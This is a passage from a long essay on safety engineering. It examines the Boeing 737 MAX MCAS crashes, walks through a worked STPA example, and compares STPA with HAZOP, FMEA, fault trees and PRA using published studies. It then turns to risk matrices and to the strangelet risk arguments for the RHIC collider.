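The change also made the pilots' reaction time matter more. KNKT reports that MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.81 degrees in three seconds. At that rate, a 0.6-degree movement ends after about two seconds, before Boeing expected the pilots to react. A 2.5-degree movement lasts about nine seconds, and pilots have to interrupt it.

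On the accident flight, the captain pulled the column back within two seconds of when MCAS first activated, but he did not use electric trim until MCAS had been moving the stabiliser for ten seconds. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back would have stopped the stabiliser from pushing the nose down. On the MAX, Boeing disabled this feature whenever MCAS was operating, because MCAS could not have worked otherwise.

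After raising the limit, Boeing reviewed the hazard assessment but did not update the stabiliser's safety assessment. It briefed the FAA's flight-test staff and changed a separate description of the system. Some people at the FAA therefore knew about the 2.5-degree limit, but its flight-control specialists may not have. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to a unit inside Boeing, and KNKT concluded that the FAA had not supervised that unit well enough.

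Boeing also proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It argued that the function worked in the background and that pilots would not expect to encounter it in normal flight. The FAA agreed. KNKT points out that their discussions did not consider what would happen if a sensor failed.

### One sensor, three possible answers

KNKT also examined whether a single sensor was reliable enough. The answer depends on the class.

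| Class of failure | Highest acceptable frequency per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion |

At the time of the Lion Air crash, the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours with two sensors on each aircraft, and one sensor had failed. KNKT put the failure rate at one in a million hours, which is a tenth of the limit for the "major" class but ten times the limit for "hazardous".

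A rate based on one failure is very uncertain. Boeing had a longer record, with 25 stick-shaker activations in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s, mostly because of angle-of-attack faults. That is about one per 10 million hours, which is the limit for a hazardous failure. Boeing might have used this record to argue for one sensor if it had classified the failure as "hazardous". A "catastrophic" classification would have ruled out a single sensor under both the one-in-a-billion limit and the rule on single failures.

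The pilots' response determined whether the failure was catastrophic. If the sensor fails once in 10 million hours, the chance of a crash stays within one in a billion per hour only when at most one crew in 100 loses control. Two of the three crews known to have faced the failure lost control. If the true rate were one in 100, the chance of at least two of three crews losing control would be about 3 in 10,000.

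The expected loss also depends heavily on this input. Suppose 5,000 aircraft each fly 2,000 hours a year with 170 people on board, and the sensor fails at the lower rate, which is once a year across the fleet. If one crew in 100 loses control, the expected loss is 1.7 deaths a year. If two crews in three do, it is 113. Connecting the second sensor, which was already on the aircraft, would have been worthwhile in either case, but with an expected loss of 113 deaths a year it would also have been very hard to argue that pilots did not need to know about MCAS.

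Reactor analysts would at least have put a probability on the pilots' errors, as they do for plant operators, but the aviation rules did not require it. KNKT found that analysts leave human error out of the probability calculation even when they rely on the crew to handle the failure. This is a weakness in how aviation applied the method. Analysts could have obtained a realistic figure by testing ordinary airline pilots in a simulator with the faulty sensor and all its false warnings.

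### From normal accidents to STAMP

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general explanation of such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island. He argued that a system will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff are, if its parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled. Complex interactions are ones that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that one event leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to step in. Perrow called such accidents normal because they come with the system, not because they happen often. He doubted that extra safety devices would solve the problem, since each one adds new interactions, and he thought some technologies, including nuclear power, should be abandoned.

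Much of Perrow's account of normal accidents fits the MAX. In each crash, one bad sensor set off a false stall warning, corrupted the airspeed and altitude readings and caused MCAS to push the nose down, and the crew had a few minutes to work out how these were connected. But Perrow reserved the term "normal accident" for cases in which several failures interact unexpectedly. MCAS relied on one sensor and did not check its reading against another. An engineer could have seen that on a diagram and fixed it, so calling the crashes an inevitable result of complexity would be too generous to Boeing.

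Leveson shares Perrow's concern with complexity and coupling but is more hopeful that engineers can address them. Her accident model, STAMP, treats safety as a property of the whole system. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on STPA, contrast this with the traditional approach of studying each part separately and combining the results. That approach works for an aircraft's weight, which is the sum of the weights of its parts, but it works less well for safety, because parts that each work as designed can still cause an accident together, as they did at Moerdijk.

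One of their examples is an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw. Its software blocked the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft, unless the weight on the wheels and the speed at which they were spinning showed that the aircraft was on the ground. The runway was very wet, so the wheels slid across the water and the software registered the aircraft as still airborne. The pilots could not use the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. The software had worked as its designers intended. The MAX is a less clear-cut example because its sensor was faulty, but MCAS also worked as designed once it had the wrong reading.

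STAMP describes this with a control loop. A controller gives commands to a process, uses the information it gets back to update its process model, and chooses the next command based on that model. At Warsaw the software's process model was "in the air" and the pilots' was "on the ground". Managers and regulators have process models too. A regulator's may be years out of date if it depends on documents that nobody has revised.

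After an accident, investigators can apply the model using CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory). For each controller, they ask what it was responsible for, what information it had and why its decisions seemed reasonable at the time. Leveson wants investigators to look beyond the physical events and the operators' actions to causes such as poor training and complacency, because these can produce many different accidents. She used CAST to analyse the Moerdijk explosion. STPA applies the same ideas before an accident, and engineers can start it when they have only a rough concept of the design.

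### A small STPA of MCAS

An STPA has four steps. The illustration below applies them with knowledge of how both aircraft crashed, so it can show how the method works but not what an analyst would have found in advance.

**Step 1: losses and hazards.** The people responsible for the system decide which losses they want to prevent, in this case death, injury and the destruction of the aircraft. The analysts then look for hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss when conditions outside it are bad enough. The main hazard is that the stabiliser has tilted so far that the pilots cannot hold the nose up. At 30,000 feet they might have time to recover, but soon after take-off they probably would not. MCAS can cause this hazard, although it protects against another, which is that the aircraft gets close to a stall without the pilots feeling the usual resistance in the column.

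The analysts restate each hazard as a constraint to prevent it. For instance, the stabiliser must never move so far that the pilots cannot hold the nose up with the column.

**Step 2: the control structure.** The analysts map who or what controls each process, and what information comes back.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | Column, electric trim, power to the stabiliser motor, hand wheel | Instruments, warnings, weight of the column, movement of the trim wheel |
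| MCAS | Nose-down movement of the stabiliser | One angle-of-attack sensor, flap position, whether the autopilot is on |
| Lion Air and its mechanics | Repairs, tests, release to service | Pilots' written reports, fault messages stored on the aircraft |
| Boeing | Design of MCAS, contents of manuals and training | Simulator trials, flight tests, reports from airlines |
| FAA | Certification, rules, supervision of Boeing | Safety assessments, briefings, audits |

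The map already shows two weaknesses. The pilots and MCAS both control the stabiliser and can work against each other. MCAS also cannot detect that its sensor is wrong, although a second sensor measures the same thing on the other side of the aircraft.

In step 3, the analysts identify **unsafe control actions** by asking when each command would lead to a hazard. Leveson's talk slides, *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, list four ways this can happen. A controller may fail to give a command that safety requires, give an unsafe one, give one too early or too late, or stop one too soon or apply it too long.

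| How the command is unsafe | MCAS pushes the nose down | Pilots trim the nose up |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | MCAS does nothing near a stall, so the column feels too light | Pilots do not trim after MCAS has pushed the nose down |
| Given when unsafe | MCAS pushes when the angle of attack is normal | Pilots trim the nose up when the aircraft is close to a stall |
| Too early or too late | MCAS pushes again before the pilots have finished correcting the last push | Pilots start trimming when the column is already too heavy to hold |
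| Too short or too long | MCAS keeps pushing until the column cannot hold the nose up | Pilots release the switch before the aircraft is back in balance |

The bottom-right entry describes what the Lion Air first officer did. The analysts can ask the same questions about organisations. For example, Boeing might raise the limit on MCAS without sending the FAA a new safety assessment, or send one after the specialists have finished their review.

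In step 4, the analysts identify loss scenarios by asking why a controller would act in these ways. If the sensor reads too high, the angle of attack in MCAS's process model is wrong, so MCAS pushes the nose down in normal flight. The analysts do not need to predict whether the sensor will be wrong because it froze, hit a bird or was miscalibrated during repair.

A pilot might trim too little for several reasons. The pilot may never have heard of MCAS. The stick shaker warns of a stall while the instruments show a fairly level aircraft at high speed. MCAS moves the stabiliser, stops and starts again, so the fault does not look like the continuous runaway that pilots learn about. A pilot who thinks the problem is a bad airspeed reading will start the airspeed checklist, as the Lion Air crew did.

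The 737's design included a message to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software mistake, the message worked only on aircraft whose owners had bought an optional display, which Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake after the MAX had entered service, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled a correction for the next update. In an STPA, the absent message counts as missing feedback to pilots and mechanics, which makes the mistake harder to treat as a minor software fault.

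The scenarios lead to more specific constraints:

- MCAS must compare both sensors and stay off if they disagree.
- MCAS must not keep pushing after the pilots have trimmed against it.
- The total movement must stay small enough for the pilots to counter with the column.
- Pilots must know that MCAS exists and be able to see when it is acting.
- Boeing must repeat the safety assessment when it changes the limit, and the FAA's specialists must see the result.

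Boeing's eventual redesign did much of this. MCAS now compares the two sensors, pushes the nose down only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020.

Under the first constraint, MCAS stays off whenever the sensors disagree. A fault in either sensor therefore disables it, so pilots will be without it about twice as often as if it depended on one sensor. This trade-off is worthwhile because airline pilots rarely get close to a stall and a diving aircraft is much worse than a light control column, but the table of unsafe control actions does not show that it is worthwhile.

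### The aviation authorities' study

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a joint project by specialists from the FAA, its European and Brazilian counterparts, the UN's civil aviation agency and NASA. The specialists learned STPA in workshops, applied it to real systems and then answered a survey. More than 80 per cent of them had worked on certification and safety assessment.

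The participants were very positive about STPA, with majorities of more than two-thirds on every question. All who answered the question on critical assumptions about people and automation thought STPA was better at identifying them. Participants reported finding flaws in real systems that other teams had overlooked. They wanted regulators to try STPA on actual applications and write guidance for it, and some wanted it to be compulsory.

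Most also believed that STPA would catch the MAX's problems more reliably than current practice. This is weak evidence for the method, because the organisers surveyed participants' opinions after discussions of the crashes and of how Boeing had missed the flaws, and nobody gave the original MCAS design to a team that did not know what had happened. Some of those surveyed had not been able to attend all of the discussions.

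The study reports several limitations. It involved about 20 people from the FAA and whichever experts the other agencies could spare. Participants gave their own views, not their agencies', and not everyone answered every question. The exercises were small, and nobody used STPA on a full certification project. Success also depends on an experienced STPA facilitator, and the FAA had too little experience and no specific guidance for judging an STPA that a manufacturer might submit.

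The list does not mention the authors' own stake in the result. Thomas wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, and Van Houdt was one of the project's two sponsors. The participants' answers may still be right, but a sceptic would want people with less at stake to repeat the exercise.

The participants thought manufacturers had little incentive to show regulators a method like STPA that finds more problems, because it could lengthen certification and raise questions that a competitor using the standard methods would never face. If so, making STPA optional may achieve little.

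### Would STPA have prevented the crashes?

The best argument against this claim is that the old methods would have been enough if Boeing had applied them with correct assumptions. KNKT's findings give this argument considerable support. Its investigators found that an ordinary analysis of part failures could have identified the single sensor as a weak point. They also thought that classing the failure as more severe than major should have led Boeing to avoid relying on one sensor. On this view, a mistaken belief about pilots kept Boeing from using adequate tools. KNKT recommended that regulators review such beliefs and require manufacturers to check them.

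Leveson complains in her slides that every accident she has seen had a PRA showing that it could not happen. The MAX only partly fits this pattern. Boeing did calculate that losing one angle-of-attack sensor while the other gave a false reading was beyond extremely improbable, but that calculation was for the airspeed and altitude displays. There was no fault tree for an unwanted MCAS activation. People who study accidents also see few of the PRAs that led engineers to fix a problem in time.

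Supporters of STPA can reply that the method is designed to expose the assumptions. Boeing's process assumed how pilots would behave and used that assumption to decide whether to look more closely. An STPA treats pilots as part of the system from the beginning, so the analysts have to list the ways a pilot might trim too little or too late and explain why a sensible person might do so. They have to do this even if somebody has already classed the failure as only "major".

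This is a real advantage, but it may not have been decisive. Boeing's engineers had stated their assumptions about pilots and had even considered repeated activations, but they wrongly believed that pilots would trim in response. A Boeing team doing an STPA could have written "pilot does not trim after MCAS has pushed the nose down", noted that trimming is basic airmanship, and moved on. To discover the mistake, someone had to test the full fault on pilots who did not know it was coming. STPA makes it more likely that someone will ask for such a test, though a good conventional analyst could ask for it too.

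The team would also have had to repeat the analysis after the limit went up, because an STPA of the 0.6-degree version would have gone out of date, just as Boeing's safety assessment did. Someone would also have needed the authority to act on the result when it threatened the plan to sell an aircraft that required no simulator training.

Hindsight makes this analysis hard to judge. The table of unsafe control actions above has eight entries, and it is easy now to pick out the ones that led to deaths. An analysis of the whole aircraft that covered a hundred functions in the same detail would have 800 entries, most of them about things that will never happen. STPA would not have ranked them, so an engineer in 2014 might have written down the right one and still spent the year working on others.

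Thomas and Van Houdt mention that regulators and industry groups used STPA to identify the MAX's weaknesses, in some cases before receiving the investigators' findings. That would be better evidence than the survey, but Thomas and Van Houdt do not explain what these groups already knew. Within weeks of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had told every airline in a bulletin that a false angle-of-attack reading could push the nose down, so an analyst who started after that had already been told the most important part of the answer.

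## A fertiliser plant and other direct comparisons of the methods

In a fair test of STPA, analysts would examine a flawed design without knowing what had gone wrong with it. Jamal and colleagues did this in 2022 with part of a fertiliser plant. Leveson considers their study the most scientific comparison of STPA with the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the process industry's usual method.

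In a HAZOP, a team divides the plant into small parts, such as pipes and tanks, and examines them one at a time. Primatech, a process-safety firm, explains that the team combines guide words like "no", "more" and "less" with quantities like flow, temperature and pressure. For "less flow" in a pipe, the team asks what could cause it, what would happen next and which safeguards would help.

### The valve that should have closed

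The fertiliser plant's HAZOP team examined a system for removing carbon dioxide before the plant started running. The team was experienced, and independent reviewers checked its work for gaps. The team produced 436 actions, mostly about alarms, procedures, control actions and interlocks, which are devices that block an unsafe step. But it did not notice that a valve supplying seal gas needed to close at every automatic shutdown of the methanator, a reactor that turns leftover carbon oxides into methane. The missing cutoff later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

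A second team then did an STPA of the same system. Its members did not know about the fire and could use only information from before the plant opened. The team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, spent less than half the time and knew the system less well. Leveson reports that it identified the causes of the fire and the corrections the plant had made afterwards. It also found other kinds of problem that the HAZOP team had not properly considered, such as conflicting commands from two controllers.

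The difference between the methods may explain this. A HAZOP team looks for deviations from what the designers intended, and here the designers had never intended the valve to close. An STPA team asks what would happen if nobody gave a particular command, and repeats the question for each command, which is a more direct way to find a missing one.

The result is encouraging for STPA, especially since the differences in team size, time and familiarity should have favoured HAZOP. But the researchers had picked a system in which a HAZOP had already missed the cause of an accident, so HAZOP could not have done better than STPA. When a HAZOP team finds a flaw and engineers fix it, there is no accident to study. To learn which method misses more, researchers would have to use both on many plants, including plants that had no accident.

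Each method had only one team, so it is also hard to separate the effect of the method from that of the people. The STPA team could ask questions about the system during its analysis. Leveson says the answers drew only on the earlier information, but she does not say who gave them, and someone who knew about the fire could have given a hint by accident. She also does not say how many recommendations the STPA team made, and identifying the valve would be a greater achievement in a list of 50 than in a list of 2,000. Leveson's co-author John Thomas helped write the study, so both the study and Leveson's account of it come from people committed to the method.

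The study did not test PRA. A HAZOP does not produce an accident frequency for the whole plant, but analysts can build a PRA from the scenarios it lists. A PRA based on this HAZOP would have left out the fire and understated the risk. The comparison is therefore evidence about how complete such lists are, but not about how well analysts estimate the frequency of the accidents they do list.

### Counting what each method finds

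In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with fault trees and with FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis), the part-by-part review of failures that NASA relied on for the Shuttle. They used students instead of experts, which made it practical to compare the methods several times.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group analysed the software for a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision-avoidance system, using a different method for each. One group applied each method to each system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis, and did not know the researchers' hypotheses. They had to write safety requirements for the software, such as a rule that the doors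 must stay shut while the train is moving.

| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements listed | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of all types of requirement | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time taken, in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

The students listed about 36 per cent more requirements with STPA than with FMEA and took about 23 per cent longer, so they also listed slightly more per minute with STPA. The differences in the number of requirements were statistically significant. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

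Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row "recall", which normally means the share of the right answers that someone finds. But they divided each count by the total that the students wrote down using all three methods, so the three shares add up to 100 per cent. A fault that every group missed would not affect the shares, even if it was deadly. A group could also raise its score by splitting one requirement into two. The types in the second row come partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA. Each group handed in one joint list per session, so the experiment produced nine lists, which is a small sample for a statistical test.

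*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) reports a much smaller difference for a system that warns a driver of a collision and then brakes if the driver does not react. One member of the team had already done an STPA of the system, and another did an FMEA without looking at the results. The first found 22 hazards with STPA and the second found 21 with FMEA, in about the same time.

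The two analysts found many of the same hazards. In the item-by-item comparison, 11 of the STPA hazards correspond to 13 of the FMEA hazards, because two of the STPA hazards each cover two FMEA hazards. This leaves 11 hazards that only the STPA analyst found (9 according to the summary) and 8 that only the FMEA analyst found. Both analysts found software hazards, although advocates of STPA had argued that FMEA could not identify software errors. The STPA analyst described the causes in more detail, including delayed signals. But the FMEA analyst had 20 years of experience in industry and the STPA analyst had five in research, and the results might have been different if they had swapped methods.

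Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods complement each other, because neither analyst found every hazard. The overlap between the two lists also allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and seeing what share of the next catch is marked. If matching entries count once, the two analysts found 30 hazards, 22 by STPA and 19 by FMEA. The FMEA analyst found 11 of the 22 STPA hazards, or half. If his 19 hazards are also half of all those that exist, there are 38 in total, and both analysts missed 8.

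This calculation assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find and that the two searches were independent, and neither assumption is likely to be true. Knight and Leveson's programmers made mistakes on the same inputs because some inputs were harder than others, and analysts probably overlook the same hazards for the same reason. The true number missed is therefore probably higher than 8.

A more basic problem with using any of these trials as evidence about rare catastrophes is that counting hazards gives each one the same weight. An analyst who finds 29 of 30 hazards may still miss the one that carries most of the risk. Jamal and colleagues avoided this by checking the analysis against a real accident, but accidents that happen soon after a plant opens are usually of the more frequent kinds. Researchers would have to watch 1,000 plants for a century to see, on average, one accident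 of a kind that happens once in 100,000 plant-years. They could instead deliberately put serious flaws into a design and see which team finds them, which would be useful but would only cover flaws that somebody had already thought of.

### When is an STPA finished?

In 2014 Leveson and several colleagues reworked an example from ARP 4761, the aviation industry's guide to safety assessment. They reported that STPA identified hazards in an aircraft's wheel brakes that the guide's methods had omitted. When engineers discussed this on a mailing list, Matthew Squair pointed out that the conventional analysis in the comparison was only the worked example printed in the guide.

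Peter Ladkin, a safety researcher at Bielefeld University, was more sympathetic. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (2014), he agreed that the usual methods miss things that engineers need to find. In 2005, a software error made a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 pitch up and down without any command from the pilots after it left Perth. He thought the usual methods could never have caught that error, and that STPA was one of several better options.

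But analysts using other methods had also found problems that an STPA had missed. In 2010 the computer scientist Daniel Jackson analysed an example from Leveson's book with Alloy, a language for describing a design so precisely that a computer can search it for violations of a rule. He found problems that were not in the STPA. Jan Sanders, in Ladkin's group, then began analysing the same example with the group's own method, OHA, and found more problems that Jackson seemed to have missed.

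The comparison doesn't show that OHA is the best of the three methods, because each analyst could start from the previous list and look for gaps in it, which is much easier than starting with nothing. Ladkin mentions the common objection that any PhD student can make a technique do better on a chosen example, but replies that many such examples are still good evidence that the older methods miss a great deal. That seems right, but the same reasoning counts against STPA whenever somebody improves on an STPA analysis.

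Ladkin's main complaint was that engineers who finish an FMEA or a fault tree cannot reliably check whether it is complete. STPA solves part of this problem. If a control structure contains 20 commands, the analysts have 80 boxes to fill in, four for each command, and anyone can see whether a box is empty. But if the analysts left a controller off the diagram, its commands have no boxes. The next step, explaining why each unsafe command might occur, has no fixed number of boxes to fill in.

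Sulaman and colleagues describe a stopping rule, proposed in earlier work by Fleming, Leveson and others, under which the analyst can stop breaking a cause down once an effective remedy is clear. This saves effort on causes that are already on the list, but the analyst still doesn't know how many are missing. The rule also depends on the analyst being right about the remedy. Boeing's engineers were wrong to think that pilots trimming the nose back up was an effective remedy for MCAS.

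In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, Leveson accepts that nobody can ensure completeness in a process that is not mathematical. She argues that a structured search still makes people consider more scenarios and take fewer shortcuts. The trials give this claim some support, but most of the favourable comparisons come from people involved in developing STPA. In *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, a 2014 review for Finland's VTT research centre, Teikari found practical experience with STPA very positive and asked for more experience from independent users.

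### Adding STPA to a reactor's PRA

Analysts can combine the methods by using STPA to look for scenarios, putting those with usable failure data into a PRA, and dealing with the rest by changing the design or the procedures. Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, tried the first part of this at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland, whose owner funded the work.

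Loviisa keeps used fuel in a pool of water, normally below 70°C. If the ordinary cooling stops, the water heats up and eventually boils away. A backup system can then pump in more water from an emergency tank, from a sump that collects water for reuse, or from an outside source such as a fire engine. The backup system has no automatic control, so people have to open the valves and switch on the pump.

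Koivisto defined the loss as fuel melting in the pool. The main hazard was that the water would boil down to the top of the fuel. He then looked for unsafe control actions, such as a field operator connecting the wrong water source, and their possible causes. In one scenario, the operator connects the pump to the emergency tank when the tank is already empty, because the instructions are wrong or he misunderstands the situation. In another, the operator makes the right connection but there is air in the pipe. The valve for letting the air out is impossible to reach during a severe accident, so the pump breaks.

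The plant's existing PRA drew on an FMEA that listed 40 ways in which 27 components could fail. Koivisto identified all 40 with STPA, although he does not say whether he had seen the list beforehand. The PRA also covered four operator errors. With STPA, he identified similar errors and gave more detail about how they could arise. For example, the PRA used a single probability for the event that the operator "fails to recognize the need" for the backup system or fails to operate it.

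That detail is hard to turn into numbers. Suppose a PRA analyst estimates the probability of this error at 1 in 100, and an STPA analyst finds five reasons for it. The PRA analyst now needs five probabilities instead of one, and may have no data for any of them. If the analyst guesses all five, the total may be no more accurate than the original estimate. But the plant's managers can still act on the reasons. If operators might connect an empty tank, the managers can have a water-level display put next to the valve without knowing how often anyone would make the mistake.

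Koivisto concluded that the benefits for PRA were "not enough to justify" using STPA at Loviisa. The ordinary FMEA was probably quicker for failures of single parts, and the plant had kept its model of human error simple to make it easier to maintain. He saw most promise in using STPA to study operator errors, a major source of uncertainty in the plant's PRA. The nuclear experts he spoke to liked the control diagram best, because it combined information from many documents and gave people from different fields something to discuss.

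This was a hard test for STPA because the system was simple and had almost no automation, and analysts had been improving the plant's PRA since the 1980s. Koivisto thinks STPA may be more useful as reactors come to depend on software. He reports that the NRC is most interested in it as a way to find unrecognised risks.

When analysts combine the methods, a scenario without a probability adds nothing to the core damage frequency, so a manager who looks only at that figure may assume they found nothing new. The analysts should list the unquantified scenarios next to the figure and say what the plant has done about each one.

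### Ranking hazards without their likelihood

Even for this simple system, Koivisto ended up with a large number of scenarios and no built-in way to rank them. The number also depended on how willing he was to combine similar causes. Designers can often remove a problem cheaply before a system is built, but the owner of an old plant cannot fix everything.

One remedy is to borrow a score from FMEA. Engineers rate each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, for likelihood and for how hard it is to detect, then multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 125. Koivisto mentions a group that added such a number to an STPA of Olkiluoto, another Finnish nuclear plant. But the score can rank rare disasters low. In Sulaman and colleagues' FMEA, a failure of the switch from automatic to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. The analyst rated an attacker sending the system false measurements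 as equally severe but very unlikely, so it scored only 5 × 1 × 3 = 15.

Many organisations use a simpler ranking called a risk matrix, which combines severity and likelihood in a table. The standard American military version looks like this:

| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
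| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

In the bottom row, a catastrophe gets the same rating as a marginal loss. That rating is sound only if the event really is improbable, and Leveson thinks nobody can predict that with any accuracy. Engineers usually build a new system because the old one was not good enough, so the old one's record may not apply. They tend to rate failures one at a time and miss combinations, and they often assume that the crew will respond correctly. Drawing on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, Leveson adds that people tend to call an event unlikely when they cannot easily imagine how it would happen.

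Leveson compared official risk assessments with STPAs of two military systems. For an upgrade of the Black Hawk helicopter, the official assessment rated the loss of the crew's flight displays as catastrophic but improbable, citing duplicate hardware and careful software development. But duplicates share any mistake in their design, and careful programming does not help if the requirements are wrong. According to her, the STPA identified realistic causes for every failure that the assessment had dismissed as improbable.

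Leveson's other example was the positioning system of a new naval vessel. The navy relied on the official assessment and ignored the STPA. Within two months the ship collided with a nuclear submarine, in a way that she says "sounds like" a scenario from the STPA. She calls this evidence anecdotal. It shows that individual ratings of "improbable" can be badly wrong, but not how often they are, because it consists of only two examples, both chosen by a critic.

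Leveson would make two changes to the matrix. Engineers would rate hazards instead of component failures, and they would replace likelihood with the strength of the available controls. She suggests four levels:

1. Engineers can eliminate the cause through the design.
2. They can make the cause less common, or control it, through the design.
3. The system or its operators can detect the problem and limit the harm.
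4. The only controls are training and procedures.

The original MCAS would have scored badly on this scale because, once the sensor failed, protection depended on the pilots responding as Boeing expected, which is the weakest kind of control. Giving it that score would not have required an estimate of how often pilots fail to respond. If MCAS had compared the readings from the two sensors, the hazard would have moved up to level 2.

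But Leveson's scale does not include how often the control is needed. Suppose that one dangerous situation arises every year and a design feature stops 99 per cent of cases, which leaves one accident in 100 years. Another arises once in 10,000 years and training stops half the cases, which leaves one accident in 20,000 years. If the two accidents are equally bad, the first situation carries 200 times the risk of the second, yet the scale puts the second in the worse category.

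Leveson acknowledges that she assumes stronger controls make an accident less likely. She considers this better than applying old failure rates to a new system or making up probabilities "out of thin air". She also accepts that people have to set priorities. For a NASA study of future crewed space missions, she and her colleagues scored hundreds of possible designs by severity and by how well engineers could reduce each hazard, then combined the scores into one ranking. The weights in such a ranking also depend on judgement, so the ranking can look more precise than it is.

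Koivisto replies to Leveson's criticism of PRA by pointing to limited budgets. In his view, the accident frequency itself is often not very interesting. Analysts can use a PRA to calculate how much each component contributes to the total risk, and the plant can then spend its money where it will do the most good. He thinks this is especially valuable for old reactors built on design principles from the 1960s.

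This is a good reply where the plant has records of how often its pumps and valves fail. It is much less convincing for an operator who misunderstands the situation, because that part of the ranking depends on an estimate nobody can check. Ranking by strength of control at least relies on controls that engineers can inspect. It is also more useful at the start of a project, when changes are still cheap and there is no detailed design from which to calculate a probability.

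## Particle colliders: when the argument is likelier to fail than the world

A particle collider accelerates two beams of particles almost to the speed of light and smashes them together. Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) to collide gold nuclei. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which mostly uses protons and reaches higher energies. Before each machine started, some people feared it would destroy the Earth. An aircraft's service record puts at least a loose limit on its failure rate, but nobody could wait for a record of accidents that would destroy the Earth.

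In 1999, as RHIC neared its first run, people asked whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek answered in *Scientific American* that this was not credible. According to Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Wilczek then added, apparently as an afterthought, that the collisions might produce strangelets. He thought a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the press took up the story.

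A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter made of strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. If such matter is more stable than ordinary matter, a negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow. It might eventually consume the planet, leaving a ball about 100 metres in radius.

### The case for safety

Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, for a review. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, they found that a strangelet disaster needed four things to be true. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, and very small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm. The lumps would also have to be negatively charged, since a positive one would attract electrons and be as harmless as any other nucleus, and the collisions would have to be able to make one. The reviewers thought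 each of these unlikely, and knew of no plausible reason to expect a negative charge or production in a collider.

They also had evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space. Over its lifetime, the Moon has survived about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei in cosmic rays and iron nuclei on its surface, with at least the energy of an older Brookhaven machine. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years.

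The Moon is an imperfect stand-in for a collider. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, anything the collision produces flies onward at close to the speed of light and would probably break up against other nuclei. In a collider, the two beams meet head-on and their momentum cancels, so a strangelet might emerge slowly enough to survive.

To close this gap, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, considered cosmic rays that hit each other in space. A few of these meet almost head-on, and any slow strangelets they produced would end up in the gas that forms stars. A contaminated star would explode much like a supernova. Astronomers see a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. Dar and his colleagues assumed that strangelets could add at most 50% to that number, and calculated that RHIC's chance of making a dangerous one was below 2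 in a billion per year, or one in 50 million over ten years. They concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

Even this argument has a gap. Jaffe and colleagues reported that if strangelets take more than about a ten-millionth of a second to decay, those made in space would decay before reaching a star, but one made at RHIC might last long enough to start a catastrophe.

### Kent's multiplication

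Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, objected to calling such a bound safe. One in 50 million is about an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack, and few people worry about that. But a strangelet would kill everybody. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the bound by the world's population:

1/50,000,000 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

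He doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. Most people are averse to risk, and under the usual principles of risk analysis, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing the expected number of people.

The claim about 500 million years was also wrong. If the yearly risk equalled the bound, the chance of destroying the Earth within that time would be about 63 per cent.

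The Brookhaven reviewers had made a similar mistake. Their most cautious bound from the Moon's survival was 1 in 100,000 over ten years, or 60,000 expected deaths. In the first version of their paper, the bound was about 1 in 10,000, which they said left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed how the mistake arose. If disaster at RHIC had been nearly certain, the Moon would have encountered about 10,000 dangerous strangelets by now, so its survival rules that out. But if the risk at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the Moon would have encountered one on average, with a 37 per cent chance of encountering none.

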